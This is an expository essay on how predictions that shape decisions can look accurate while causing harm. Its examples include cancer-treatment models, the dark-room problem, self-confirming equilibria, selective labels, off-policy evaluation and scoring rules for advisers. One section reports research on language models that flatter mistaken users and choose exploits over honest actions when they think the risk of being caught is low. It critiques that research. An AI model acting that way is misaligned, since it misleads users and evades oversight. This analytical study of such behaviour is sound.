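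The model correctly gives a patient with a fast-growing tumour a 40% chance of surviving if the centre continues giving everyone radiotherapy. Because the figure is low, the centre withholds radiotherapy from her, which halves her chance. If she dies, her death seems to confirm the poor forecast. Meanwhile, patients with slow-growing tumours still receive radiotherapy that doesn't help them.

Medical researchers often judge such a model by its discrimination, or how well it separates patients who survive from those who die. They usually measure this with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after deployment because the gap between the groups has widened. The average squared error on actual outcomes also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22, even though one patient in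 ten who would have survived now dies.

The mistake here is to use a forecast of survival as a forecast of benefit from treatment. This can happen without the confounding in the earlier hospital example. The centre treated everyone, so no hidden factors determined who was treated, and the model correctly describes survival under that policy.

Calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, does reveal a change. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. If the centre then retrains the model, the new one predicts 20% for these patients and 60% for the others, and the treatment decisions stay the same. The new model is performatively stable and its own-action error against the true probabilities is zero, but survival remains ten percentage points lower than when everyone received radiotherapy.

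Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a surprising result about calibration. Suppose that a centre used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only the group whose forecast is above a threshold. For each group x, the change in the outcome probability is

$$\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\right)\left(P(Y=1 \mid x, \text{treated}) - P(Y=1 \mid x, \text{untreated})\right)$$

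where π is 1 if the group receives treatment and 0 if it doesn't. A model calibrated on the old data can stay calibrated only if this product is zero for every group. Either the treatment decision didn't change, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

"Useless" here refers only to the predicted outcome. A model that led doctors to stop an ineffective treatment would stay calibrated for survival and still achieve the centre's original aim of sparing patients the side effects. The proof also assumes that there are two groups with different forecasts and that the model is not retrained. If one forecast covered several kinds of patient, some could gain and others lose while the average outcome stayed the same.

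The same mechanism can make a good model look bad. In another invented case, a hospital uses a model to warn of a dangerous complication. Without treatment, 60% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients develop it, and the groups are equally large. Doctors act on the warnings and give the high-risk patients preventive treatment, which cuts their rate to 15%. The overall rate falls from 40% to 17.5%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because patients with a warning now have fewer complications than those without one.

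A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw this model and bring the complications back. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such cases "beneficial self-defeating". They show that a rise in AUC can be good or bad, depending on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one and whether the predicted event is desirable. In simulations, some models were harmful even though their AUC rose, including when treatment effects were moderate. These results cover simple cases with one yes-or-no feature, but they show that monitoring accuracy alone isn't safe.

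Doctors sometimes can't tell from the affected patients whether a prediction was wrong. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. These patients then die whether or not they could have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. In both cases, the records show a correct prediction of death.

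*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a mistaken prediction can persist. Suppose a hospital denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology improves, some of these patients might benefit from it, but the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them receive it.

### The dark-room problem

An agent that can choose where to go can make its forecasts accurate even more simply, by staying where nothing happens. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) raise this as an objection to predictive processing, a group of theories in which the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. A dark, silent room offers almost no surprises, so a mind with that aim should want to stay there, yet people find such places unbearable. Their objection is to a theory of human psychology, but it applies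 to any agent rewarded only for accurately predicting the results of its own actions.

An agent whose only goal is accurate prediction could stay in a dark room and predict its own starvation perfectly. Hunger would not necessarily drive it out because, as Sun and Firestone point out, hunger in a dark room only gets worse and is therefore easy to predict.

Scoring forecasts against true probabilities instead of outcomes solves only part of the problem. A perfect model of a fair coin then scores as well as a perfect model of an empty room, so the agent has no reason to avoid chance events it understands. But it still has a reason to avoid anything its model predicts badly, which includes most places it has never been.

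One reply is that the agent has built-in preferences in the form of predictions. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that living things predict favourable states, such as adequate blood sugar, and keep predicting them even during a famine. These predictions become increasingly false if the agent stays in the room, but it can make them true by leaving to find food. The simulated bacterium's preference for positive gradients works the same way.

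This does make the agent leave the room, but in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone ask why it works. They first imagine a room where an intravenous drip and a thermostat keep the body in perfect balance, and doubt that anyone would stay there either. One could add further optimistic predictions about friends and mountain hikes, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. The theory was supposed to replace desires with predictions, but it still seems to rely on desires, relabelled as predictions.

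They also point to pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to keep watch. If predictions worked like goals, this one should make the person drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues had proposed that confidence helps determine whether a prediction leads to action or is revised to fit the evidence. But people can be very confident of something they are trying to prevent, so confidence alone doesn't seem to determine which happens.

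The other reply gives the agent a reason to seek information. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising its prediction error over the long term has to learn about the world, even if it makes more errors at first. Their formal version uses expected free energy, which includes an information term like the one in the bacterium simulation. In the short run, that term can lower own-action accuracy, as it did for the information-only bacteria.

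Curiosity explains why an agent would leave the room while there is still something to learn, but not what it should do afterwards. Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song, and a terminally ill patient who takes a long-planned trip. Neither activity is likely to improve anyone's predictions much. They also object that "long-term" could mean a day or a lifetime, which lets the theory fit almost any behaviour. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail, and regard the general principle as a framework for producing testable models.

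The dispute is easier to resolve for agent design than for psychology. Either reply can keep an agent out of the dark room, but both do so by adding another objective to immediate accuracy. Built-in preferences give the agent a goal, while an information bonus makes it explore but doesn't determine which of two familiar places is better. Sun and Firestone's rejoinder makes a strong case that minimising error can't explain what people value unless the theory specifies those values separately, though it doesn't prove that predictive processing is false.

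### Several forecasts can come true

In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast could come true despite people's reactions to it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, let R(ŷ) be the probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast ŷ. If R is continuous and stays between 0 and 1, at least one forecast satisfies

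$$\hat y = R(\hat y)$$

so at least one forecast comes true after publication. But there may be several, with very different consequences.

Suppose an agency publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it announces 10% or less, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 2%. If it announces 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true probability is 99%. Between these points, the true probability rises linearly with the announced one. Forecasts of 2%, about 16% and 99% would each match the true probability after publication, so calibration can't be used to choose between them.

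Squared error on actual outcomes does favor the 99% forecast. Its expected value is 0.0196 for the 2% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast, because a 99% chance of failure leaves less uncertainty than a 2% chance. An agency rewarded only for accuracy would therefore do best by causing the bank run. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, the 99% forecast is performatively optimal.

Even very demanding accuracy tests don't establish that a predictor is valuable when its forecasts influence events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find such predictors whose forecasts are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, but raises the question of whether they are valuable.

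Own-action accuracy can therefore show that forecasts match events under the decisions they currently lead to, which is useful for a car that has to avoid the traffic around it. But neither high accuracy nor a fall in accuracy shows whether those decisions are good or bad.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a medical model helps by randomly choosing which caregivers can use it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The cancer centre's model would fail such a trial no matter how accurate retraining made it, and the complication warning would pass even with an AUC below one half. If a trial isn't feasible, outcomes can be compared before and after deployment, but this is riskier because other treatments and policies may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest building models that predict what would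 happen under each treatment, so that doctors can compare the options.

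## Actions the agent never takes

An agent can keep a false belief about an action it never takes, because the belief doesn't increase its own-action error. The hospital that withheld life support, the agent with model C and the bacteria that only tumbled could all have kept such beliefs. Economists have worked out when these beliefs persist, including when the agent compares its model with better ones.

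### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined an equilibrium in games where each player's strategy is the best one given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens during play. The beliefs can be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. Since no player ever observes anything that contradicts their beliefs, nobody has a reason to change.

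The idea also applies to a single agent. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) describes an artist who chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2 in every period, at a cost of a(a + 0.5). His average sales are (a + b)ω, where b is his talent and ω is the demand for art. The true values are b = 1 and ω = 2, so his average profit is 2 at effort 0, 2.5 at effort 1 and 1 at effort 2. The artist knows the sales formula but is convinced that his talent is 2, and he estimates demand from his sales.

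At effort 1 he sells 4 on average. Because he believes his talent is 2, he infers that demand is only 4/3, and at that level of demand effort isn't worth its cost. So he stops making an effort. He now sells 2, from which he infers that demand is 1, and effort looks even less worthwhile. From then on, his sales forecasts are right on average. He also predicts that effort 1 would earn a profit of 1.5. It would actually earn 2.5, but he never makes the effort that would reveal this. The mistake costs him 0.5 in every period.

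### Models that cannot fit everything

The overconfident artist ends up with a model that fits all his data. Many agents have no such model available, because the truth is more complicated than anything they can represent. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the theory to these agents. Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of outcomes after action a, and let Q_θ(·|a) be the distribution that the agent's model predicts with parameters θ. If the agent takes each action a with frequency π(a), the best-fitting parameters are

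$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\, D_{KL}\left(Q(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\right)$$

where D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's beliefs include only parameters in Θ*(π), and every action it takes is optimal given those beliefs. The sum is a form of own-action error, with the agent's own choices as weights. An action it never takes has a weight of zero, so predictions about that action can be wrong by any amount.

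Suppose, for example, that an underconfident artist believes he has no talent (b = 0). At effort 1 his sales are 4, so he infers a demand of 4 and effort 2 looks best. At effort 2 his sales are 6, so he infers a demand of 3 and effort 1 looks best. As Ba points out, he will switch between the two forever, and no single estimate of demand can explain all his sales.

If sales vary around their average with a normal distribution of variance 1, each divergence is half the squared difference between predicted and true average sales. With a share p of his time spent at effort 1, the artist's best-fitting demand minimises

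$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(\omega - 4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p)\,(2\omega - 6)^2$$

The agent is indifferent between the two efforts at a demand of 3.5, which is the best fit when p = 0.8. In the Berk-Nash equilibrium he therefore chooses effort 1 80% of the time and effort 2 the rest of the time.

| | Overconfident artist | Underconfident artist | Artist who knows his talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed talent (truth 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
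| Long-run effort | 0 | 1 (80%) or 2 (20%) | 1 |
| Estimated demand (truth 2) | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Squared error in predicting average sales | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average profit | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Own-action error doesn't distinguish the overconfident artist from the one who knows his talent. It also ranks the underconfident artist last, even though he earns more than the overconfident one.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents who learn in this way settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. When the models an agent considers include the true one, this equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also single out one predicted distribution, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

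Their theory also covers agents who try every action regularly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But the student usually does better after a poor performance and worse after a good one. The instructor ignores this regression to the mean and attributes the change to the feedback. Because criticism mostly follows poor performances, it appears to help, while praise appears to harm.

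The error then reinforces itself. Esponda and Pouzo assume that the instructor incurs a penalty for dishonest feedback, in proportion to how far the performance was from average. Suppose performances have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is twice the distance from the mean. The only consistent outcome is that the instructor criticises every performance below about 0.88, which is 81% of them. She believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and that praise lowers it by 1.43, even though she keeps using both kinds of feedback. If she chose between them by coin toss, the average first performance would be 0 in both groups, and she would estimate that neither has any effect.

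### When a wrong model survives comparison with rivals

An agent may keep a wrong model even when it has a better one to compare it with. Ba studies an agent that uses one model at a time but tracks how well a rival explains the same data. The agent calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the rival divided by their probability under the current model, and switches to the rival when this ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Statisticians often treat a ratio of 20 as strong evidence.

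A model persists against a rival if there is some chance that the agent eventually settles on the model for good. Ba proves that a model can persist against every possible rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent using it could end up in permanently. Some self-confirming equilibria can't hold the agent permanently. For example, the agent may be indifferent between the equilibrium action and another one, so chance variations in the data keep leading it to try the other.

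The underconfident artist's model has no self-confirming equilibrium, so he will abandon it if he considers the true model as an alternative. Once he has settled into his pattern, each period of sales favours the true model by 0.2 nats on average. He will switch after about 15 periods if his threshold is 20, and even a threshold of a million only delays the switch to about 70 periods.

The overconfident artist may never switch. While he makes no effort, his model with a demand of 1 predicts his sales exactly as well as the true model does. The probability of the data under his model is therefore at least the weight he initially gave to a demand of 1 times their probability under the true model. If that weight was more than 5%, the true model can't reach a ratio of 20. Ba shows that, in general, a model can persist against all rivals only if it starts with a combined weight above 1/threshold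 on the parameters that support its self-confirming equilibria. A correct model that spreads its initial weight thinly over many possibilities can fail to meet this condition, so a simple wrong model is sometimes harder to dislodge than a correct one.

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, applies the result to investors. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never learn that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and gradually discover the true state of the market. *Which Misspecifications Persist* reaches a similar conclusion by studying a population in which a few people adopt a broader model. If the existing behaviour is a self-confirming equilibrium, the broader model can't explain the data any better, so the population keeps its mistaken beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

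Ba assumes that the agent never runs an experiment to find out which model is better. If the overconfident artist alternated between efforts 0 and 1 for long enough, he would find that one level of effort implies a demand of 1 and the other a demand of 4/3, and his model would lose to the true one. Lowering the threshold is a worse solution than experimenting, because it also makes an agent more likely to abandon a correct model because of random noise.

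### Epistemic Traps: sycophancy as a self-confirming belief

Language models sometimes agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that sycophancy, hallucination and deception are the best actions available to an agent whose model of the world is wrong. On this account, they persist because they produce data that fit the wrong model, and they are not training errors that better rewards will remove.

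In their account of sycophancy, a language model can either agree with a mistaken user or correct him. People approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The language model can't represent these as two separate numbers. It has a single parameter θ, and predicts approval with probability θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it corrects. If it agrees in a share π_S of cases, the value of θ that best fits its data is

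$$\theta^* = \pi_S\, p_S + (1 - \pi_S)(1 - p_H)$$

It agrees if θ* is above 0.5 and corrects if θ* is below 0.5.

Suppose correction wins approval 90% of the time and agreement only 60%. A language model that always agrees arrives at θ* = 0.6. It then predicts that correction would win approval only 40% of the time, so it continues to agree. Its own-action error is zero, and its regret is 0.3. It can escape this pattern if it corrects users in more than 20% of cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than sycophancy isn't enough. In their model, honesty is the only lasting behaviour if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it.

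They tested this on six language models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. Each model received questions from a user with a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. A program then awarded a satisfaction score of 0 or 1 at random, with fixed probabilities p_S and p_H. In the prompt, they instructed the model to maximise this score and listed the results of its last ten choices. They tested a 10 × 10 grid of reward probabilities, with ten 50-step runs for each combination.

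| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Theory | Behaviour of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | always correct | almost no agreement |
| above 0.5 | below 0.5 | always agree | almost total agreement |
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | either, depending on the start | wide variation |
| below 0.5 | below 0.5 | switch back and forth | most frequent switching |

The results match the theory's broad predictions, but simpler explanations predict much the same pattern. One is that the agent repeats an action after a reward and switches after a failure, without any model of what people approve of. If agreement has a 20% chance of reward and correction 40%, an agent following this rule switches at 69% of steps. With chances of 60% and 90%, it switches at only 16%. The short history could also cause switching, because a model that sees only its last ten results may no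 longer see the failures that led it to give up an action.

An agent can also get stuck without a wrong model when both rewards are high. If it estimates each action's chance of approval separately, it may keep agreeing, win approval 60% of the time, and never try correcting because its initial estimate for correcting was lower. Xu and colleagues compare their theory with an agent that already knows both probabilities and so can't get stuck. A comparison with an agent that has to learn them from its own choices would have been more informative. They could also have asked each language model, after a long run of agreement, to estimate the probability that a correction would win approval. Their theory predicts an answer close to one minus the approval rate for agreeing.

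The experiment did not change the models' weights, so it is at most indirect evidence about how sycophancy arises in training. It does show that models respond to rewards in their prompt roughly as the theory predicts.

The second experiment, on deception, gives weaker support, because its results mainly show that the models followed their instructions. The models chose between an honest action worth 10 points and an exploit worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if security caught them, so honesty scores better on average when the chance of being caught is above 45%. Some models nearly always chose the exploit, even as that chance approached 100%, but their prompt had told them that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Other models, whose prompt put the risk above 90%, hardly ever chose the exploit, even when there was no risk at all.

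Ba's theorem also separates two cases that Xu and colleagues group together. A model that always agrees with users can be right about everything it observes, so measuring its accuracy on its own actions would not expose its mistake. The same measure would expose a model that expects a 10% risk of being caught but is caught nearly every time, because that model is wrong about its own actions and would do worse than a correct model in any comparison.

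### Selective labels: loans nobody made

Banks face the same difficulty when they reject a loan applicant, because they never learn whether that person would have repaid. Judges who deny bail likewise never learn whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome, or label.

Suppose a loan earns a bank 10 if the customer repays and loses it 40 otherwise, so lending is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 80%. The bank's model gives applicants with short credit histories a 60% chance of repaying, but the true figure is 90%. The bank rejects all of them and misses an average profit of 5 on each. Its forecasts for the customers it accepts may be perfectly calibrated, so checking the loans it made will not reveal the error.

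If the model had overrated this group instead, the bank would have lent to them, and the defaults would have exposed the error. An agent tends to find out when it has overrated an action, because it takes the action and sees the result, but not when it has underrated one. An agent that retrains on its own data is therefore likely to end up too cautious about the actions it avoids, like Ba's pessimistic investors.

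Old loans may not show how often applicants with short credit histories would repay. Perhaps a loan officer once accepted a few of these applicants after meeting them in person. If she was a good judge of character, they repaid more often than the applicants she rejected would have. Her impression of them is then an unrecorded confounder.

It can also be hard to tell how good the decision-maker is. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that when there are two possible actions and only the chosen action's outcome is visible, no scoring function can distinguish better-informed decision-makers from less-informed ones.

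### What it costs to find out

The bank could lend to 100 of these applicants as an experiment. If the true repayment rate is 60%, as its model predicts, it will lose about 1,000. If the rate is 90%, it will earn about 500 and measure the rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is enough to show that lending to this group is profitable. Most of the value would come from later loans to similar applicants, whom the bank would otherwise have kept rejecting.

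A judge can't release defendants at random to see what happens. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The lenient judges' decisions provide some of the missing outcomes, though only for defendants whom at least one judge would release.

**Reweighting logged outcomes.** If a program made some of its past choices at random and stored the probabilities, a tester can use the records to estimate how a different policy would do. This is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method, inverse-probability weighting, gives more weight to actions that were rare in the logs:

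$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{q(a_i \mid s_i)}\; r_i$$

Here q is the program's probability of choosing the logged action, π is the new policy's probability of choosing it, and r is the outcome.

Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories applied, the bank lent to each with a probability of 0.1, and 90 of the 100 who received a loan repaid it. To estimate the repayment rate if everyone got a loan, the tester counts each repaid loan as 1/0.1 = 10 and every other applicant as zero, then averages over all 1,000. The estimate is 900/1,000 = 0.9, which is correct, but its standard error is about 0.09, compared with less than 0.01 if all 1,000 had received a loan. The bank would need 91 times as many applicants to get that precision with a lending probability of 0.1.

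Much of this noise comes from chance variation in the number of loans. If the bank happened to make 115 loans and 104 customers repaid, the estimated repayment rate would be 1.04, even though a rate can't exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n avoids this and reduces the standard error to 0.03 in the example, though in general it introduces a small bias.

If the lending probability was 0, the method fails completely. All 1,000 terms in the sum are then 0, so the estimated repayment rate is 0 whatever the true rate is. The estimate doesn't vary between samples, so its standard error is also 0 and doesn't reveal the problem, and more records of the same kind would not help.

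Long sequences cause a similar problem, because the weights for successive actions multiply. If a program chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps, only about one run in a million will match any particular plan. When people choose the actions, the tester must also estimate the probability of each choice, and an unrecorded confounder can make those estimates wrong.

**Doubly robust estimates.** A tester can reduce the noise by starting from a model's prediction and using the logged outcomes only to correct it. If m(s) is the predicted repayment rate, the estimate for lending to everyone is

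$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(s_i) + \frac{L_i}{q(s_i)}\left(r_i - m(s_i)\right)\right]$$

where L is 1 if the applicant got a loan and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability of getting one. With the bank's wrong prediction of 0.6, the estimate is still 0.9 on average, and the standard error falls from 0.09 to 0.04. With a correct prediction of 0.9, the standard error is 0.03.

The method is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Suppose the tester believes that the lending probability was 0.2 when it was really 0.1. If the prediction is correct, the estimate still averages the correct value, 0.9. If the prediction is also wrong, at 0.6, the estimate averages 0.75. If the bank never lent to these applicants, the tester has no outcomes with which to correct the prediction, so the estimate is just the 0.6 that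 the tester wanted to check.

**Restarting a simulator.** In a simulator, a tester can save a situation, try one action, return to the saved situation and try another. This reveals the outcomes of all the alternatives and therefore the regret. Using the same random numbers each time makes the comparison more precise. If two actions' total rewards each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of their difference is 20, compared with 200 for independent runs, so a tenth as many runs give the same precision. Testers can make the same kind of comparison in latent world models, which make their predictions in a learned internal representation.

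Building a simulator takes work, and trusting it is risky because it is itself a predictive model that may be wrong about actions nobody has tried in the real world. A bank could build a detailed simulation of its customers from past loans, but the simulation would still lack evidence about the applicants the bank had always rejected.

### Scoring a forecaster whose advice decides the action

Sometimes the predictions come from an adviser, either a person or a program, with an interest in its score. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting honest probabilities. Squared error and the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, are both proper when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

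An ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the forecasts determine which action is taken and the score depends only on that action's outcome. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that only one action is carried out, so the rule can't test the forecasts for the others.

Suppose a firm must choose between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 10% chance. It asks a forecaster for both probabilities and chooses the project with the higher forecast. If she is honest, the firm chooses A, and her expected log score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If she claims that A has only a 5% chance but tells the truth about B, the firm chooses B, and her expected score is 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 = −0.33. The lie improves her score and reduces the firm's chance of success from 50% to 10%, and the firm can't test her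 forecast for A because it never carries out that project.

The log score rewards an accurate forecast of almost certain failure as much as one of almost certain success, so the forecaster prefers predictable projects to good ones. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule with this symmetry can guarantee honest forecasts when the decision-maker always takes the best-looking action. The general difficulty, described in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), is that the advice changes which outcome anyone observes. It disappears when the relevant outcome will happen anyway. For example, if someone advises on whether to carry an umbrella, the weather will show how good the advice was even if nobody follows it.

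**Choosing at random.** Yiling Chen and Ian Kash showed that a rule can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses a rule of this kind, which divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If φ_a is that probability and S_a is an ordinary proper score for action a, the forecaster's expected score is

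$$\sum_a \varphi_a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[S_a]}{\varphi_a} = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[S_a]$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them. This is the same correction as in off-policy evaluation.

If the firm takes the better-looking project with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an honest forecaster now expects a score of −0.69 − 0.33 = −1.02. Claiming that project A has a 5% chance of success would lower the expected score to −1.85. But the firm must sometimes take the worse project, which lowers its chance of success from 50% to 46%.

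Taking the worse project only 1% of the time would reduce the loss to 0.4 percentage points. The forecaster's score would then vary enormously, because the firm would have to multiply it by 100 whenever it took that project. The firm must also take the worse project whenever the draw selects it, and a forecaster who doubts that it will can again lie without penalty.

**Always taking the best-looking action.** Honest advice is still possible without random choices if the score also rewards success. Let r be the forecast for the chosen project and let y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rule

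$$S = y - (r - y)^2$$

adds a bonus for success to the usual squared-error penalty. If the true probability of success is μ, an honest forecast has an expected score of μ². This is 0.25 for project A and 0.01 for project B, so the forecaster does best to steer the firm towards A and to report its chances honestly.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer found that, for outcomes of any value, such rules can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about anything else. Suppose two projects have the same expected profit, but one has more predictable results. If the score favoured the predictable one, the forecaster would still recommend it when it was slightly less profitable. The expected score can therefore depend only on expected profit, which leaves the forecaster no incentive to describe the risks accurately.

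**Competition between forecasters.** *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes asking several forecasters and scoring them against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker takes the action that received the most favourable forecast. If one forecaster falsely gives project A a 5% chance, the decision-maker will still choose A if an honest rival gives it 50%. If the first forecaster instead claims a 60% chance for project B, the decision-maker will choose B, but her expected log score will be −0.88, compared with −0.33 for her honest rival. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the same action as with a single honest forecaster. The method seems most relevant to forecasters with the same information, such as copies of one program.

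Forecasts for the projects the firm rejects still do not affect anyone's score. A forecaster could give project B a 10% or 40% chance and get the same score, so the firm would learn that A was the better choice but not by how much.

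## Measuring only the errors that affect a decision

A firm choosing between two projects needs to know which one is better, but not by how much. A small error in a model's predictions can therefore change the choice even when a much larger one would not. Several error measures count an error only to the extent that it leads to a worse decision. To use them, a tester has to say which decisions the model is for.

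### One choice between two routes

Suppose a driver can take the motorway, which will take 50 minutes, or the coast road, which will take 60. One model predicts 30 and 40 minutes. Its mean squared error is 400, but a driver who uses it to pick the faster road will still take the motorway. Another model predicts 56 and 54 minutes. Its mean squared error is 36, but using it would lead the driver to take the coast road and arrive 10 minutes later.

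In general, let v(a) be the true value of action a, e(a) the amount by which the model overrates it, and a* the best action. The model ranks a above a* only if

$$e(a) - e(a^*) > v(a^*) - v(a)$$

An error that is the same for every action cancels when the actions' predicted values are compared. Errors that differ between actions also leave the choice unchanged, as long as the difference is smaller than the true gap in value.

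The motorway forecast of 30 minutes is harmless only for the choice of route. If the driver also uses it to decide when to leave for an appointment, she will be 20 minutes late.

### Every score for a yes-or-no forecast implies a set of decisions

A theorem from statistics shows that even seemingly neutral scores, such as squared error, contain an assumption about which decisions matter. A tester who doesn't know how people will use a forecast therefore can't avoid that assumption by choosing such a score.

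*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) builds up the theorem from a decision about whether to carry an umbrella. If Alice carries one, her loss is 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, her loss is 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Wrongly leaving it at home therefore adds 3 to her loss, and wrongly carrying it adds 2. She should carry it if the probability of rain is above 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. A forecast of 41% therefore leads to the same choice as one of 99%, but a forecast of 39% means she should leave it at home.

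Any choice between acting and not acting on a yes-or-no event has such a threshold, c. If we rescale the losses from the two mistakes to add up to 1, the loss is c for acting needlessly and 1 − c for failing to act. Let r be the true probability and p the forecast. The expected loss is (1 − r)c from acting and r(1 − c) from not acting, so the difference is c − r. An error in the forecast therefore leads to the wrong choice only if c lies between r and p, and it then increases the expected loss by the distance from c to r.

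Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that proper scoring rules add up such losses over all thresholds. Each rule has its own weight function w(c), which is never negative, and the expected penalty for forecasting p instead of r is

$$\int_r^p (c - r)\,w(c)\,dc$$

Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, and every such weight function gives a proper score. Levinstein interprets the weight at c as the probability of facing a decision with threshold c, multiplied by the stakes of that decision.

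The Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, weights all thresholds equally. With w(c) = 2, the integral is (p − r)². The log score has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as high at a threshold of 1% as at 50%, so it suits decisions about rare but serious events. The spherical score, which is less common, weights a threshold of 50% nearly three times as heavily as thresholds near 0 or 1.

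These weights can change which model is better. In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients have a 1% risk of a disease and the other half have a 50% risk.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for low-risk patients (truth 1%) | 0.01% | 1% |
| Forecast for high-risk patients (truth 50%) | 50% | 60% |
| Excess Brier score | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Excess log score | 0.018 | 0.010 |
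| Thresholds that lead to wrong decisions | 0.01% to 1% | 50% to 60% |

The Brier score ranks model D far ahead, and the log score ranks model E ahead. If doctors use the forecasts to decide whether to give a cheap vaccine, which is worth giving once a patient's risk reaches 0.5%, relying on model D will deny it to half the patients who should have it. If they use the forecasts to decide whether to do a biopsy, with a threshold somewhere between 5% and 20%, the two models are equally good.

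The same calculation shows which errors matter for the bacterium that could run or tumble. Levinstein's version assumes the decision doesn't influence the event, as carrying an umbrella doesn't influence rain. The bacterium's move does influence whether it succeeds, but the known success rate of tumbling, 0.5, can serve as the threshold for running. Model B's error about running is harmless because it covers only thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, while Model C's covers thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, including 0.5, and leads to the wrong move.

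Medical statisticians have used the theorem to build scores for particular uses. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) averages the losses only over a plausible range of thresholds. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) instead weights the thresholds with a smooth function. For example, if missing a case is typically about seven times as bad as treating someone needlessly, the weight can peak at a threshold of 1/8 and spread over other thresholds to allow for patients who weigh the two mistakes differently.

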